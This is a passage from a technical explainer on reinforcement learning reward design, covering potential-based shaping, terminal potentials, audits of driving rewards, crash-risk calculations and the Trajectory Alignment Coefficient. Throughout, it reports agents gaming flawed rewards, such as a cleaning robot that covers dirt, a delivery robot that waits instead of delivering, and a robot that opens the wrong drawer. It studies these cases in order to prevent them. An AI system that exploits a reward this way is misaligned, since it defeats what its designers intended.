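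Rewards written by language models can have the same fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or make the agent put off finishing. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can make a route through that milestone score higher than a better route that avoids it.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned the idea of taking hints back into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s) (phi), called its *potential*, which is a rough judgement of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

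F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor used in training. The agent gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves.

Suppose a run passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every potential in the middle of the run, which mathematicians call telescoping. Only the two ends remain:

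γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the other term is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so optimal and nearly optimal policies stay that way. Some steps around a loop can still earn a positive extra reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

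Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

They tested the method on a grid where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, a rough estimate of the total reward the agent would receive on the way there. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential also depended on how many it had collected. These potentials substantially reduced learning time.

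The ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would earn from that state. With this potential, the best action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative one. A designer who could calculate the ideal potential would already have solved the task, so in practice designers use estimates.

### What happens at the end of a run

The guarantee depends on the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) being zero. In a run that never ends, the term shrinks towards zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the run ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to 0.

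*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how nonzero potentials in final states can change which choice an agent prefers. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ at 0.9, and leaving out the starting potential that both choices share, the first is worth 900 and the second 109. The agent therefore picks the state with no reward, as it would for any γ above about 0.1. Setting both final potentials to 0 restores the original choice between 0 and 100.

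The rule also applies when a time limit cuts a run short. The agent's final state then needs a potential of 0, even if that state keeps its usual potential in other runs. Otherwise, the shaping leaves an error whose size depends on the discount factor and the time limit. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) studies navigation with a limit of 324 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 40 steps and a discount factor of 0.95, the maximum rises to 13%.

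### Two formulas that look alike

Ibrahim and colleagues print the shaping formula in two versions. Their equation 1 is correct:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their equation 13 multiplies the whole difference by the discount factor:

R′ = R + γ[Φ(s′) − Φ(s)]

Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10 and stays there for ever. Under equation 1, it receives 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 for the move and then 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for each step it stays. The discounted total is

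9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0

Under equation 13, it receives the same 9 for the move and then 0 for each step it stays, so it keeps a net gain of 9.

That gain can change which policy is best. Suppose a delivery robot starts at a depot with potential 0, one step from the customer's door, which has potential 10. On the second step, the robot can either hand over the parcel, which earns 5 and ends the run, or wait at the door forever.

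| Plan | Return without hints | Return under equation 1 | Return under equation 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the parcel | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Wait at the door for ever | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Equation 1 leaves both returns unchanged because the starting potential is 0. Under equation 13, the robot gets the highest return by never handing over the parcel. The delivery reward would have to exceed 9 to change that.

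The penalty of 1 per step under equation 1 looks odd, but it is what makes the formula safe. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* splits the correct term into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The first part is the plain change in potential. The second penalizes the agent for being in a promising state (or rewards it, if potentials are negative). Equation 13 is the plain change multiplied by γ, so it omits the penalty. Designers who use the plain change without a discount factor make the same mistake. Grześ explains that such a reward preserves the best policy only if the designer fits it to the environment's transition probabilities. At a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty is only 1% of the potential per step, but over 324 steps it can add up to more than three times the largest potential. When γ is 1, all three versions are the same, so a designer who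 tests a formula without discounting won't notice the mistake.

Ibrahim and colleagues repeat the pattern in equation 18, which rewards an agent for changes in its "difference" from a reference state. If that difference is a distance, the printed formula also has the wrong sign, because moving closer earns a negative reward.

The benchmark software Safety-Gymnasium uses the same form in its *Goal* tasks. The agent's progress reward is the reduction in its distance to the goal, multiplied by a number the documentation calls a discount factor. This matches equation 13 if the potential is minus the distance. This reward does no harm if getting closer is part of what the task is meant to measure, but a designer shouldn't assume that it is a neutral hint.

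### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee still holds if the extra reward is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in the two states. The agent has to pay back the same potential that it received. If the designer raises a state's potential from 10 to 12 while the agent is there, the agent still pays back 10 when it leaves.

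*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. Final states still need a potential of 0. The original evidence for faster learning is limited. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the 2012 study used a small maze and a simple coordination game, and did not compare against other algorithms.

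### Advice about actions

*Potential-based advice* assigns a potential to each state-action pair, so a designer can suggest which actions to take as well as which states to reach. The extra rewards still telescope, but the remaining term now depends on the agent's first action.

Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8, and the designer recommends the better one by giving it a potential of 5. Shaping subtracts each action's potential from its value, so the agent learns values of 5 and 8 and picks the worse action. The agent has to add the potentials back when it chooses, which restores the values to 10 and 8. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that some advice must change how the agent selects actions rather than the reward.

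Ibrahim and colleagues describe a later method that turns any extra reward into advice by learning a second set of value estimates. They report faster learning with little extra computation, but say the work is mainly theoretical and lacks practical applications. The method's potentials also depend on actions, so the agent needs the same correction.

### Hints for teams of agents

When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The guarantee therefore covers *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria, but again only if final states have a potential of 0. Grześ describes a two-agent game with final rewards of 10, −10 and 9. The −10 outcome is not an equilibrium, because one agent could avoid it by acting differently at the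 start. Giving that final state a large enough potential makes the outcome an equilibrium.

Even with the right final potentials, shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Ibrahim and colleagues treat this mainly as an advantage, because good hints can lead a team to a better joint result.

*Difference rewards* address a separate problem, which is working out how much each agent contributed. If G is the group's score, agent i receives

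Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i)

The second term estimates how the group would have done without agent i, or with agent i's action replaced by a fixed default. Agent i's own action doesn't affect that term, so an action raises the agent's reward only if it raises the group's score. This is why the driver in the earlier traffic example took the longer road.

Calculating the second term requires a formula for the group's score and information about the whole system. In a study of a crowded-beach problem and scheduling power generators, difference rewards generally beat potential-based shaping when these were available. Ibrahim and colleagues describe two ways to combine the methods. DRiP adds potential-based hints to difference rewards. Agents learned fastest with it in tests, but someone has to design the potential. CaP uses the group's estimated score without the agent as an automatic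 potential, which keeps the guarantee about equilibria. Using both together didn't help further and sometimes made performance worse.

A difference reward trains each agent to raise the group's score, so it also passes on any flaw in that score. If the score for a road network counts only travel time, the reward gives drivers no reason to avoid a street because it is outside a school.

### Learned weights and exploration bonuses

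BiPaRS, the method with two nested searches described earlier, doesn't require hints to be potential-based. If r is the original reward and f is the designer's hint, the agent trains on

r + z × f

where z is a learned weight that can vary between situations. With the bicycle, the outer search could reduce the weight on approaching the target, because circling earns nothing from the original reward. BiPaRS suppressed harmful hints in the tests mentioned earlier, but it needs some original reward to compare the weights. If no policy ever reaches the goal, every weight looks equally good, so the method may work worst where rewards are rarest.

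Exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, so the designer doesn't need to know which states represent progress. One version, described earlier, counts visits. Another, VIME, rewards experiences that improve the agent's model of how the environment works. In the comparison that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, VIME did better on a simulated running robot, counting did better on a swimming robot that gathers objects, and the two were about equal on the Mountain Car task. A third method, RUNE, trains several reward models on people's preferences and gives a bonus in states where their scores differ. It raised success rates on robot-arm tasks, although the scores are also less trustworthy in those states.

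Bonuses like these are not potential-based, so the guarantee does not cover them. They are safest when they fade. As the agent revisits a state, the count rises and the bonus shrinks until the original reward dominates. The animated water in Pokémon Red kept the bonus from fading. Hints can also adjust the bonuses, which in one set of maze experiments reduced the time the agent spent exploring irrelevant areas.

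### What the guarantee leaves out

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy, but an agent may never reach it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) stresses that the theorem behind this guarantee does not cover how fast an agent learns. A bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by steering exploration away from useful areas. In a simulated taxi task described by Ibrahim and colleagues, an agent with misleading hints learned only after prolonged training.

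Wiewiora (2003) explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. Many learning algorithms keep *Q-values*, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proved that, given the same experiences, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect on these algorithms as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values without using hints. On this view, a hint is a first guess that the agent corrects as it learns. If the guess is too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, but it grows much more slowly if the guess is optimistic and the environment has no randomness.

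Müller and Kudenko showed that even an ideal potential can fail. On the 25-by-25 grid, an agent whose Q-values all started at 0 learned quickly. When they started at 1 or −1, the agent still had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. If the initial values are too high, the agent has to try every action, possibly several times, before it can tell which is best. If they are too low, it may keep repeating whichever poor action it tried first.

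The correct formula can even penalise progress. At a discount factor of 0.9, moving from a potential of 10 to 11 earns 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1. The agent gets a positive reward only if the potential rises by more than a ninth. Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to every potential except those of final states, to match the agent's initial Q-values and the usual reward per step. On a grid with a reward only at the goal, the matching constant was the only one that led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. But when each step gave a reward of −1, some runs with the matching constant learned very quickly, while others got stuck. The constant made every ending attractive, including the time limit, so in the stuck runs the agent kept returning to a place where an earlier run had timed out.

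Dangerous endings can attract an agent for the same reason. In the navigation task from *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, one potential is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, as a fraction of the starting distance. Halfway there, a step forward earns at most 0.12 in extra reward. Stepping into lava earns 0.5, because it ends the run and the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards add up to the same total whether the agent reaches the goal or ends in the lava, so a fully trained agent gains nothing from the lava. An agent that has not yet learned what it would earn by going on can still be drawn to it. This matters most when training a physical robot, which one such step could destroy.

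The guarantee also means that any flaw in the original reward remains. Osei gave the cleaning robot potential-based hints that drew it towards the nearest dirt or, when it was carrying some, towards the bin. Without a penalty for covering dirt, the robot still learned to cheat by covering it. The hints may even have made this easier to discover, since a robot standing on dirt can cover it in one action but needs several to deliver it. Osei writes that shaping cannot introduce a new gap between the proxy and the true objective. That is correct for the best policy if the potential is 0 at the 40-step limit, a condition Osei's statement of the theorem omits. But the existing gap already made covering dirt worthwhile, and no potential would have closed it.

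## Checking a reward before training on it

Osei exposed the flaw in the cleaning robot's reward before training anything, by comparing the scores of two hand-written policies. Checks like this need only a few example runs and some arithmetic, so they are much faster than training an agent to see what it does.

### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues set out eight checks for reward functions. The table gives them as a procedure, following the 2023 journal version of their paper.

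| Check | What the designer does | Remedy | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Look for rewards for how the agent acts, and ask whether a known method makes them safe | Keep hints separate from the true reward, make them safe or remove them | Flaw |
| Wrong preferences | Take two runs that everyone ranks the same way, and compare their returns | Change the reward to match | Flaw |
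| Wrong risk tolerance | Find the chance of failure at which acting and doing nothing earn the same | Match a level of risk that people accept | Flaw |
| Loopholes | If an agent misbehaves, compare its return with that of the same run without the misbehaviour | Stop rewarding the loophole | Flaw |
| Missing outcomes | List what people care about, and look for anything the reward omits | Add it | Flaw |
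| Redundant outcomes | Look for two terms that measure the same thing | Remove the overlap | Warning |
| Trial and error | Ask whether someone adjusted the reward until an agent behaved well | Use what the agent does only to measure outcomes better or to tune separate hints | Warning |
| Incomplete description | Write down the reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions | Publish them with reasons | Warning |

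In the 2024 lecture, Knox calls comparing preferences "the most powerful method I'm aware of". The method needs only one pair of runs that everyone ranks the same way, and if the reward ranks them the opposite way, the error is hard to dismiss. The method doesn't measure how serious the flaw is, though a strong human preference for the lower-scoring run suggests a serious one.

The check for missing outcomes is harder to apply because people can disagree about which outcomes a reward should include, and a reward for a complicated task will nearly always omit something. The preprint treated an omission only as a warning, but the journal version treats it as a flaw.

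Designers normally run the loophole check after an agent has misbehaved, but they can do the same calculation before training for a loophole that is easy to imagine, such as circling a target that keeps reappearing.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, most of them at leading robotics and machine learning venues. They studied ten in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and ending conditions, so Knox's team wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

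Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping, and two more arguably did. One reward penalised a car for having its turn signal on. Of the ten papers studied in detail, eight clearly used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe. All ten rewards omitted at least one outcome that the auditors considered necessary. Eight research teams explained how they designed their rewards, and all eight used trial and error.

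Seven of the ten rewards gave a higher return to a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. One of the other three did not allow this comparison, because collisions appeared to be impossible in that paper's task. The table shows four of the nine that did, using estimates from the preprint's appendix.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
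|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Liang and colleagues, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Isele and colleagues, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Only the last of these four ranks parking above crashing. In the first, the car earned 1 for each metre of progress and the damage term subtracted at most 0.00002, so the damage penalty for wrecking the car was no more than the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. In the second, hitting a pedestrian subtracted 100, which a car travelling at 60 km/h earned back in a sixth of a second.

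The estimates depend on assumptions about speed and distance, and the auditors often assumed a 1 km trip. Most of the gaps are too wide for reasonable changes in these assumptions to reverse them. One of the seven failures came from a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard. Excluding that game, six of eight rewards failed.

All nine rewards scored completing the trip higher than either alternative, so they would not necessarily teach a good driver to crash. The flaw matters when the agent can't reliably complete the trip, for example because an obstacle blocks the road or because it still drives poorly.

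The figure of seven in nine also covers research only up to 2020, though later papers suggest that the weakness persisted. The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues describes the crash problem and lists twelve papers that used a fixed penalty for any collision, but it doesn't repeat the calculation. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) still finds the usual safety terms too simple for real roads and proposes one based on two formal models of safe driving, Nvidia's Safety Force Field and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

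### How much risk a reward allows

A reward can rank a crash below parking and still encourage reckless driving. Suppose a 10 km trip scores 100 if the car arrives, 0 if it stays parked and −50 if it crashes halfway. Let p be the chance of success at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

0 = 100p − 50(1 − p), so p = 1/3

At this break-even point, the car completes one trip for every two that end in a crash. It drives 10 km on the completed trip and 5 km before each crash, so it crashes twice in 20 km, or once every 10 km. Any policy that crashes less often than that earns more reward than parking.

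Knox and colleagues give the general formula:

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a successful trip

If parking scores 0, p / (1 − p) is the size of the crash penalty divided by the score for success, so the designer can calculate a penalty from an acceptable crash rate.

| Score for a crash | Break-even distance per crash |
|---|---|
| −50 | 10 km |
| −1,000 | 105 km |
| −100,000 | 10,005 km |
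| −9,999,950 | 1,000,000 km |

Allowing no more than one crash per million kilometres takes a crash score of about −10 million, 200,000 times the original penalty.

The break-even distance also depends on the score for parking. Suppose the designer adds a penalty for delay, so that a parked car scores −20 and the other scores stay the same. With the crash score at about −10 million, the break-even distance falls from 1,000,000 km to about 833,000 km, which makes a higher crash rate acceptable even though the crash penalty hasn't changed.

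Only two of the nine audited rewards ranked parking above crashing, and both allowed far too much risk. The reward in a 2019 paper by Cai and colleagues broke even at 1.02 km per crash, and the one by Isele and colleagues at 0.11 km. (For the first, the preprint prints a crash return of −515.71, but the formula and the stated speed give about −2,342, which is the value that leads to 1.02 km.)

For comparison, the auditors estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 to 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

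The comparison with human drivers is rough because the human figures count police-reported crashes on all kinds of roads. In the task used by Cai and colleagues, the car moved through crowds at an average of about 1.4 metres per second, roughly walking pace, where collisions may be more frequent and less severe. Even allowing for these differences, a 2,000-fold gap is too large for the rewards to be suitable for real traffic.

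Such large penalties could teach an untrained agent never to move. It crashes often, so parking is its best choice, and it can't improve if it never drives. Knox and colleagues say a designer can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or add carefully designed shaping. They add that no single smaller penalty would solve the problem, because one that suits a beginner is too small for a better driver. They suggest basing the true reward on the acceptable level of risk and keeping it fixed, while training with a collision penalty that starts small and rises to its full value as the agent improves.

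The reply separates how bad a crash is from how strongly the agent should avoid one while learning, two questions that designers often combine. But Knox and colleagues leave it to later work to show that agents can learn well this way. Rare crashes are also hard to learn from. At one crash per million kilometres, an agent making 10 km trips would crash about once in 100,000 trips, so it would have very little data for estimating the risk.

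A training program can also shrink a large penalty through *clipping*, which Knox warns about. Clipping limits every reward to a fixed range. Suppose the reward is 1 for arriving and −1,000,000 for crashing, and the program clips rewards to between −1 and 1. The reward for a crash then becomes −1. On a 10 km trip, with a reward of 0 for parking, the break-even distance falls from about 10 million km to 15 km. The risk calculation should therefore use the rewards that the learning algorithm receives.

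### Scoring a reward against people's rankings

The crash test gives a yes-or-no answer for one pair of runs. To compare two imperfect rewards, a designer needs to know how often each agrees with people. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposes a score for this, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*.

A person ranks several runs, or gives preferences between pairs of them. The options can include gambles, such as a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash. The designer then ranks the same options by expected return. In the paper's driving example, the two rankings differ:

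| Option | Person's ranking | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 1 | 10 |
| Stay parked | 2 | 0 |
| 90% safe trip, 10% crash | 3 | 4 |
| Crash | 4 | −50 |

Let P be the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree. Let X be the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y the number tied only by the person. The coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y))

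The coefficient runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Here there are no ties, and the rankings agree on five of the six pairs. They disagree only about whether parking is better than the gamble, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

Changing the crash score to −100 reduces the gamble's expected return to −1, below parking, and raises the coefficient to 1. But the reward still allows too much risk. A car with a 9% chance of crashing would have an expected return of 0.1, slightly more than parking. The coefficient doesn't reflect this because the person only considered a 10% chance. A designer who cares about rare crashes has to calculate the risk separately or include gambles with much smaller chances of a crash, which people may find hard to judge.

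The coefficient also counts every pair equally. Twelve runs make 66 pairs. If a reward ranks 65 of them correctly but places a fatal crash above staying parked, it scores 0.97. It gets the same score if its only mistake is swapping two nearly identical safe trips. A designer should therefore check which pairs the reward misranks, as well as the coefficient.

The method doesn't require a true reward, unlike EPIC, the distance measure described earlier. Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged in tasks that never end, as long as the runs in each comparison start the same way. They found that coefficients based on 12 varied runs correlated highly with those based on 1,200, although they tested this in only one small grid world.

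A study with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning also used that grid world, called Hungry-Thirsty. The agent has to find food and water, can't eat while thirsty, and should spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 runs and chose which of two reward functions fitted it better. Everyone did this under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a chart comparing the rankings.

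| Information provided | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Mental workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With the coefficient and chart | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants also worked faster with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the times exclude the work of producing the ranking. The accuracy figures probably overstate the benefit in practice, because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure the researchers later used to judge the trained agents. The coefficient was therefore based on nearly perfect information about what counted as success.

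### Designing and learning rewards with the coefficient

In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder job of setting the eight weights in a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better run in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs.

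All eleven participants could see the return that their weights gave to each run, and six of them also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the finished rewards landed on the pad in 63% of runs when the rewards came from the group that saw the coefficient, and in 20% when they came from the other group. Participants who saw the coefficient also reported a 30% lower workload.

This study is better evidence than the grid-world study, because participants designed rewards and a person supplied the preferences. But the groups were tiny and the results within each varied widely, with standard errors of 18 and 20 percentage points. The difference was only just statistically significant on a one-sided test for improvement. The coefficient also didn't save much work, since participants with it changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it.

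Muslimani and colleagues therefore developed *Soft-TAC*, which lets a program learn the reward by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. For each pair of runs, with returns G₁ and G₂, the program calculates

y × tanh(α × (G₁ − G₂))

where y is 1 if the person preferred the first run and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and α (alpha) controls how quickly it approaches those limits. The program adjusts the reward to raise the average over all pairs.

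Rewards learned this way from the 148 Lunar Lander preferences led to successful landings in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for the standard method of learning from preferences, though the difference could be due to chance. The simulation's hand-written reward achieved 100%, so fitting the preferences was still far from specifying the task well.

Soft-TAC did better in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the researchers preferred whichever run had the shorter lap time. Agents averaged 270.7 seconds per lap with Soft-TAC, 277.7 with the standard method and 276.0 with the default reward. Some preferences did not fit the reward's form. Under the standard method, these conflicted with the others and kept the weight on progress down at 0.5, whereas Soft-TAC gave them little influence and raised the weight to 7.

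### When the stated preferences are wrong

Ignoring preferences that are hard to fit helps when they are mistakes. Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, random errors don't change which reward is best under Soft-TAC. The proof assumes that each answer is more likely right than wrong and that some available reward fits all the correct preferences.

The proof doesn't cover errors that people make consistently. In the driving example, suppose the person underestimates the danger and ranks the 10% chance of a crash above staying parked. The reward with a crash score of −50 then agrees with every answer and gets a coefficient of 1, while the better reward, with a crash score of −100, gets 0.67. A designer relying on the coefficient would choose the more dangerous reward. Muslimani and colleagues warn more generally that the coefficient can mislead if stated preferences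 don't reflect what people really believe.

People can also misjudge what they see, as they did with the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Comparing the reward with their choices would not have exposed this mistake, because both contained it.

### Testing a learned reward on the agent's first attempts

A reward model may score successes above failures and still encourage one kind of failure. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated robot that was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet and trained on scores from Robometer, a reward model that judges camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures.

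Two common checks missed the problem. The success rate was rising, and when Robometer was given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was opening a wrong drawer, that fell to 54%, little better than guessing. In most failures the robot made little progress, and Robometer scored those runs low, so its overall accuracy hid how poorly it distinguished the right drawer from a wrong one.

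Before training, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all runs together 0.32. Training makes a behaviour more common when it scores higher than the behaviour it can replace. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored well above average, so both became more common, while runs that achieved little became less common.

Luo and colleagues turn this into a check:

1. Run the untrained or partly trained policy once on the test situations.
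2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher, on average, than the runs they could replace.

The check needed between 120 and 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. It was right in all nine of the paper's studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube that sat near a similar decoy. The check flagged one of three arrangements, and training in that arrangement raised the share of runs in which the robot stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements, that share fell from 18% to zero.

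The problem also carried over to a physical robot. Policies trained in simulation on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24% of 120 trials, compared with 10% for policies trained on task completion.

The researchers also repaired the reward by returning every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position after each simulated run, then rendering the images again and scoring the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward, and training no longer made it noticeably more common. The repair needs a simulator that can reset objects. The nine studies covered only two simulated tasks and one kind of failure, so the check may be less reliable elsewhere.

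### Behaviour nobody thought to compare

All these checks depend on what someone chooses to compare. In the earlier example of an agent that can circle a target or head for a finish line, a designer might compare finishing at step 12, finishing at step 20 and never moving. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are 8.9, 8.2 and 0, which is the right order, so the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 1. Circling forever earns more than any of these, 32.7, but the designer didn't include it in the comparison.

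Designers can check a reward on a wider range of examples. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using different kinds of runs, and collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. Such runs may reveal some exploits, but collecting them this way requires some of the training that the check was meant to avoid.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require running the environment. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and list measurable outcomes with a likely range for each. A program then creates hypothetical runs by choosing values within those ranges, and presents them in pairs for comparison. One question might be whether a few critical COVID-19 cases under a long, strict lockdown would be better than more cases under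 looser rules. Each pair differs in at most two outcomes, which should make it easier to judge. The program learns a weight for each outcome from the answers, and selects the pairs that would settle the most disagreement.

The researchers tested the method on pandemic policy, insulin treatment and motorway driving. Its rewards matched the true ones more closely, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, than rewards that a language model wrote directly. They did at least as well as rewards learned from preferences between real runs. But the answers came from a language model or a formula, so the study didn't test whether people can judge imagined runs reliably.

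Imagined runs can include combinations that no agent has yet produced, which may help a designer notice a bad trade-off, but they vary only the listed outcomes. The evaluation was similarly limited because its 500 test runs came from agents training on the true reward, so their training did not reward them for exploiting flaws in the learned one.

The robot check also requires someone to name the failure in advance. Luo and colleagues looked for robots that handled the wrong object, so they could have missed another kind of exploit among the remaining failures. Someone checking the NetHack reward might have compared quick and slow routes to the Oracle, or runs in which the character died on the way, but would hardly have thought to include a hallucinated Oracle on the first level.

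## Revising a reward after seeing what it produces

Some flaws, like the hallucinated Oracle in NetHack, become visible only after an agent has trained on the reward. Designers therefore tend to work in a loop of proposing a reward, training an agent on it, looking at what the agent does, and revising the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. All eight driving teams in the audit described earlier had also used trial and error.

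Surveys encourage designers to revise a reward after seeing what it produces. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, advise testing a reward repeatedly. But each revision fits the reward more closely to the designer's algorithm and test setting. If agents perform better after ten revisions, the reward may describe the task better, or it may only suit that algorithm.

### Fitting a reward to one algorithm

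Booth and colleagues measured this effect in Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world from the previous section. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. A run lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step.

Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each condition: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The researchers tried 5,196 combinations and trained ten agents on each with the Q-learning algorithm. They repeated this with different discount factors and learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates). They scored each reward by the number of steps on which agents were not hungry over the whole of training.

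A reward's rank depended heavily on the setting. The correlations between rankings in different settings were only 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The researchers also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks, on 107 rewards written by people, and found correlations of −0.08 to 0.25.

The table shows two rewards that did well in one setting and badly in another. The four numbers follow the order above.

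| Reward | Setting | Average steps not hungry | Total steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, −1, 0.1 | Q-learning, discount factor 0.8 | 94,300 | 400,000 |
| −1, −1, −1, 0.1 | Q-learning, discount factor 0.99 | 12,600 | 400,000 |
| −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | DDQN algorithm | 138,900 | 1,000,000 |
| −0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 | A2C algorithm | 15,000 | 1,000,000 |

These cases are well supported, because the researchers repeated the Q-learning ones 1,000 times and the others 30 times. The low correlations are weaker evidence of how common the problem is, because averages over ten agents are noisy, and noise pushes any correlation towards zero. The score also covers all of training, so a reward that teaches the right behaviour slowly ranks below one that teaches it quickly.

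Overfitting also distorts comparisons between algorithms. Suppose a team tunes a reward while its algorithm includes a new component, then removes the component to see whether it helped. Performance may drop only because the reward was tuned for the algorithm with that component.

### How experts revise their rewards

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, work on the same task for an hour. Participants chose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. They trained at least three agents and talked through their reasoning. They received $40, plus $10 if their final choice ranked among the ten best. Food and water moved to new corners each time a participant trained an agent, so a good reward had to work in every layout.

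All the available algorithms could learn from the plain reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise. Even so, 97% of participants added shaping, and they tried about four different rewards each. The researchers then calculated the best policy under each submitted reward. This policy showed the intended behaviour for 83% of the rewards when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were as far apart as possible. The other 53% of participants had submitted a reward that described the wrong task in at least one layout.

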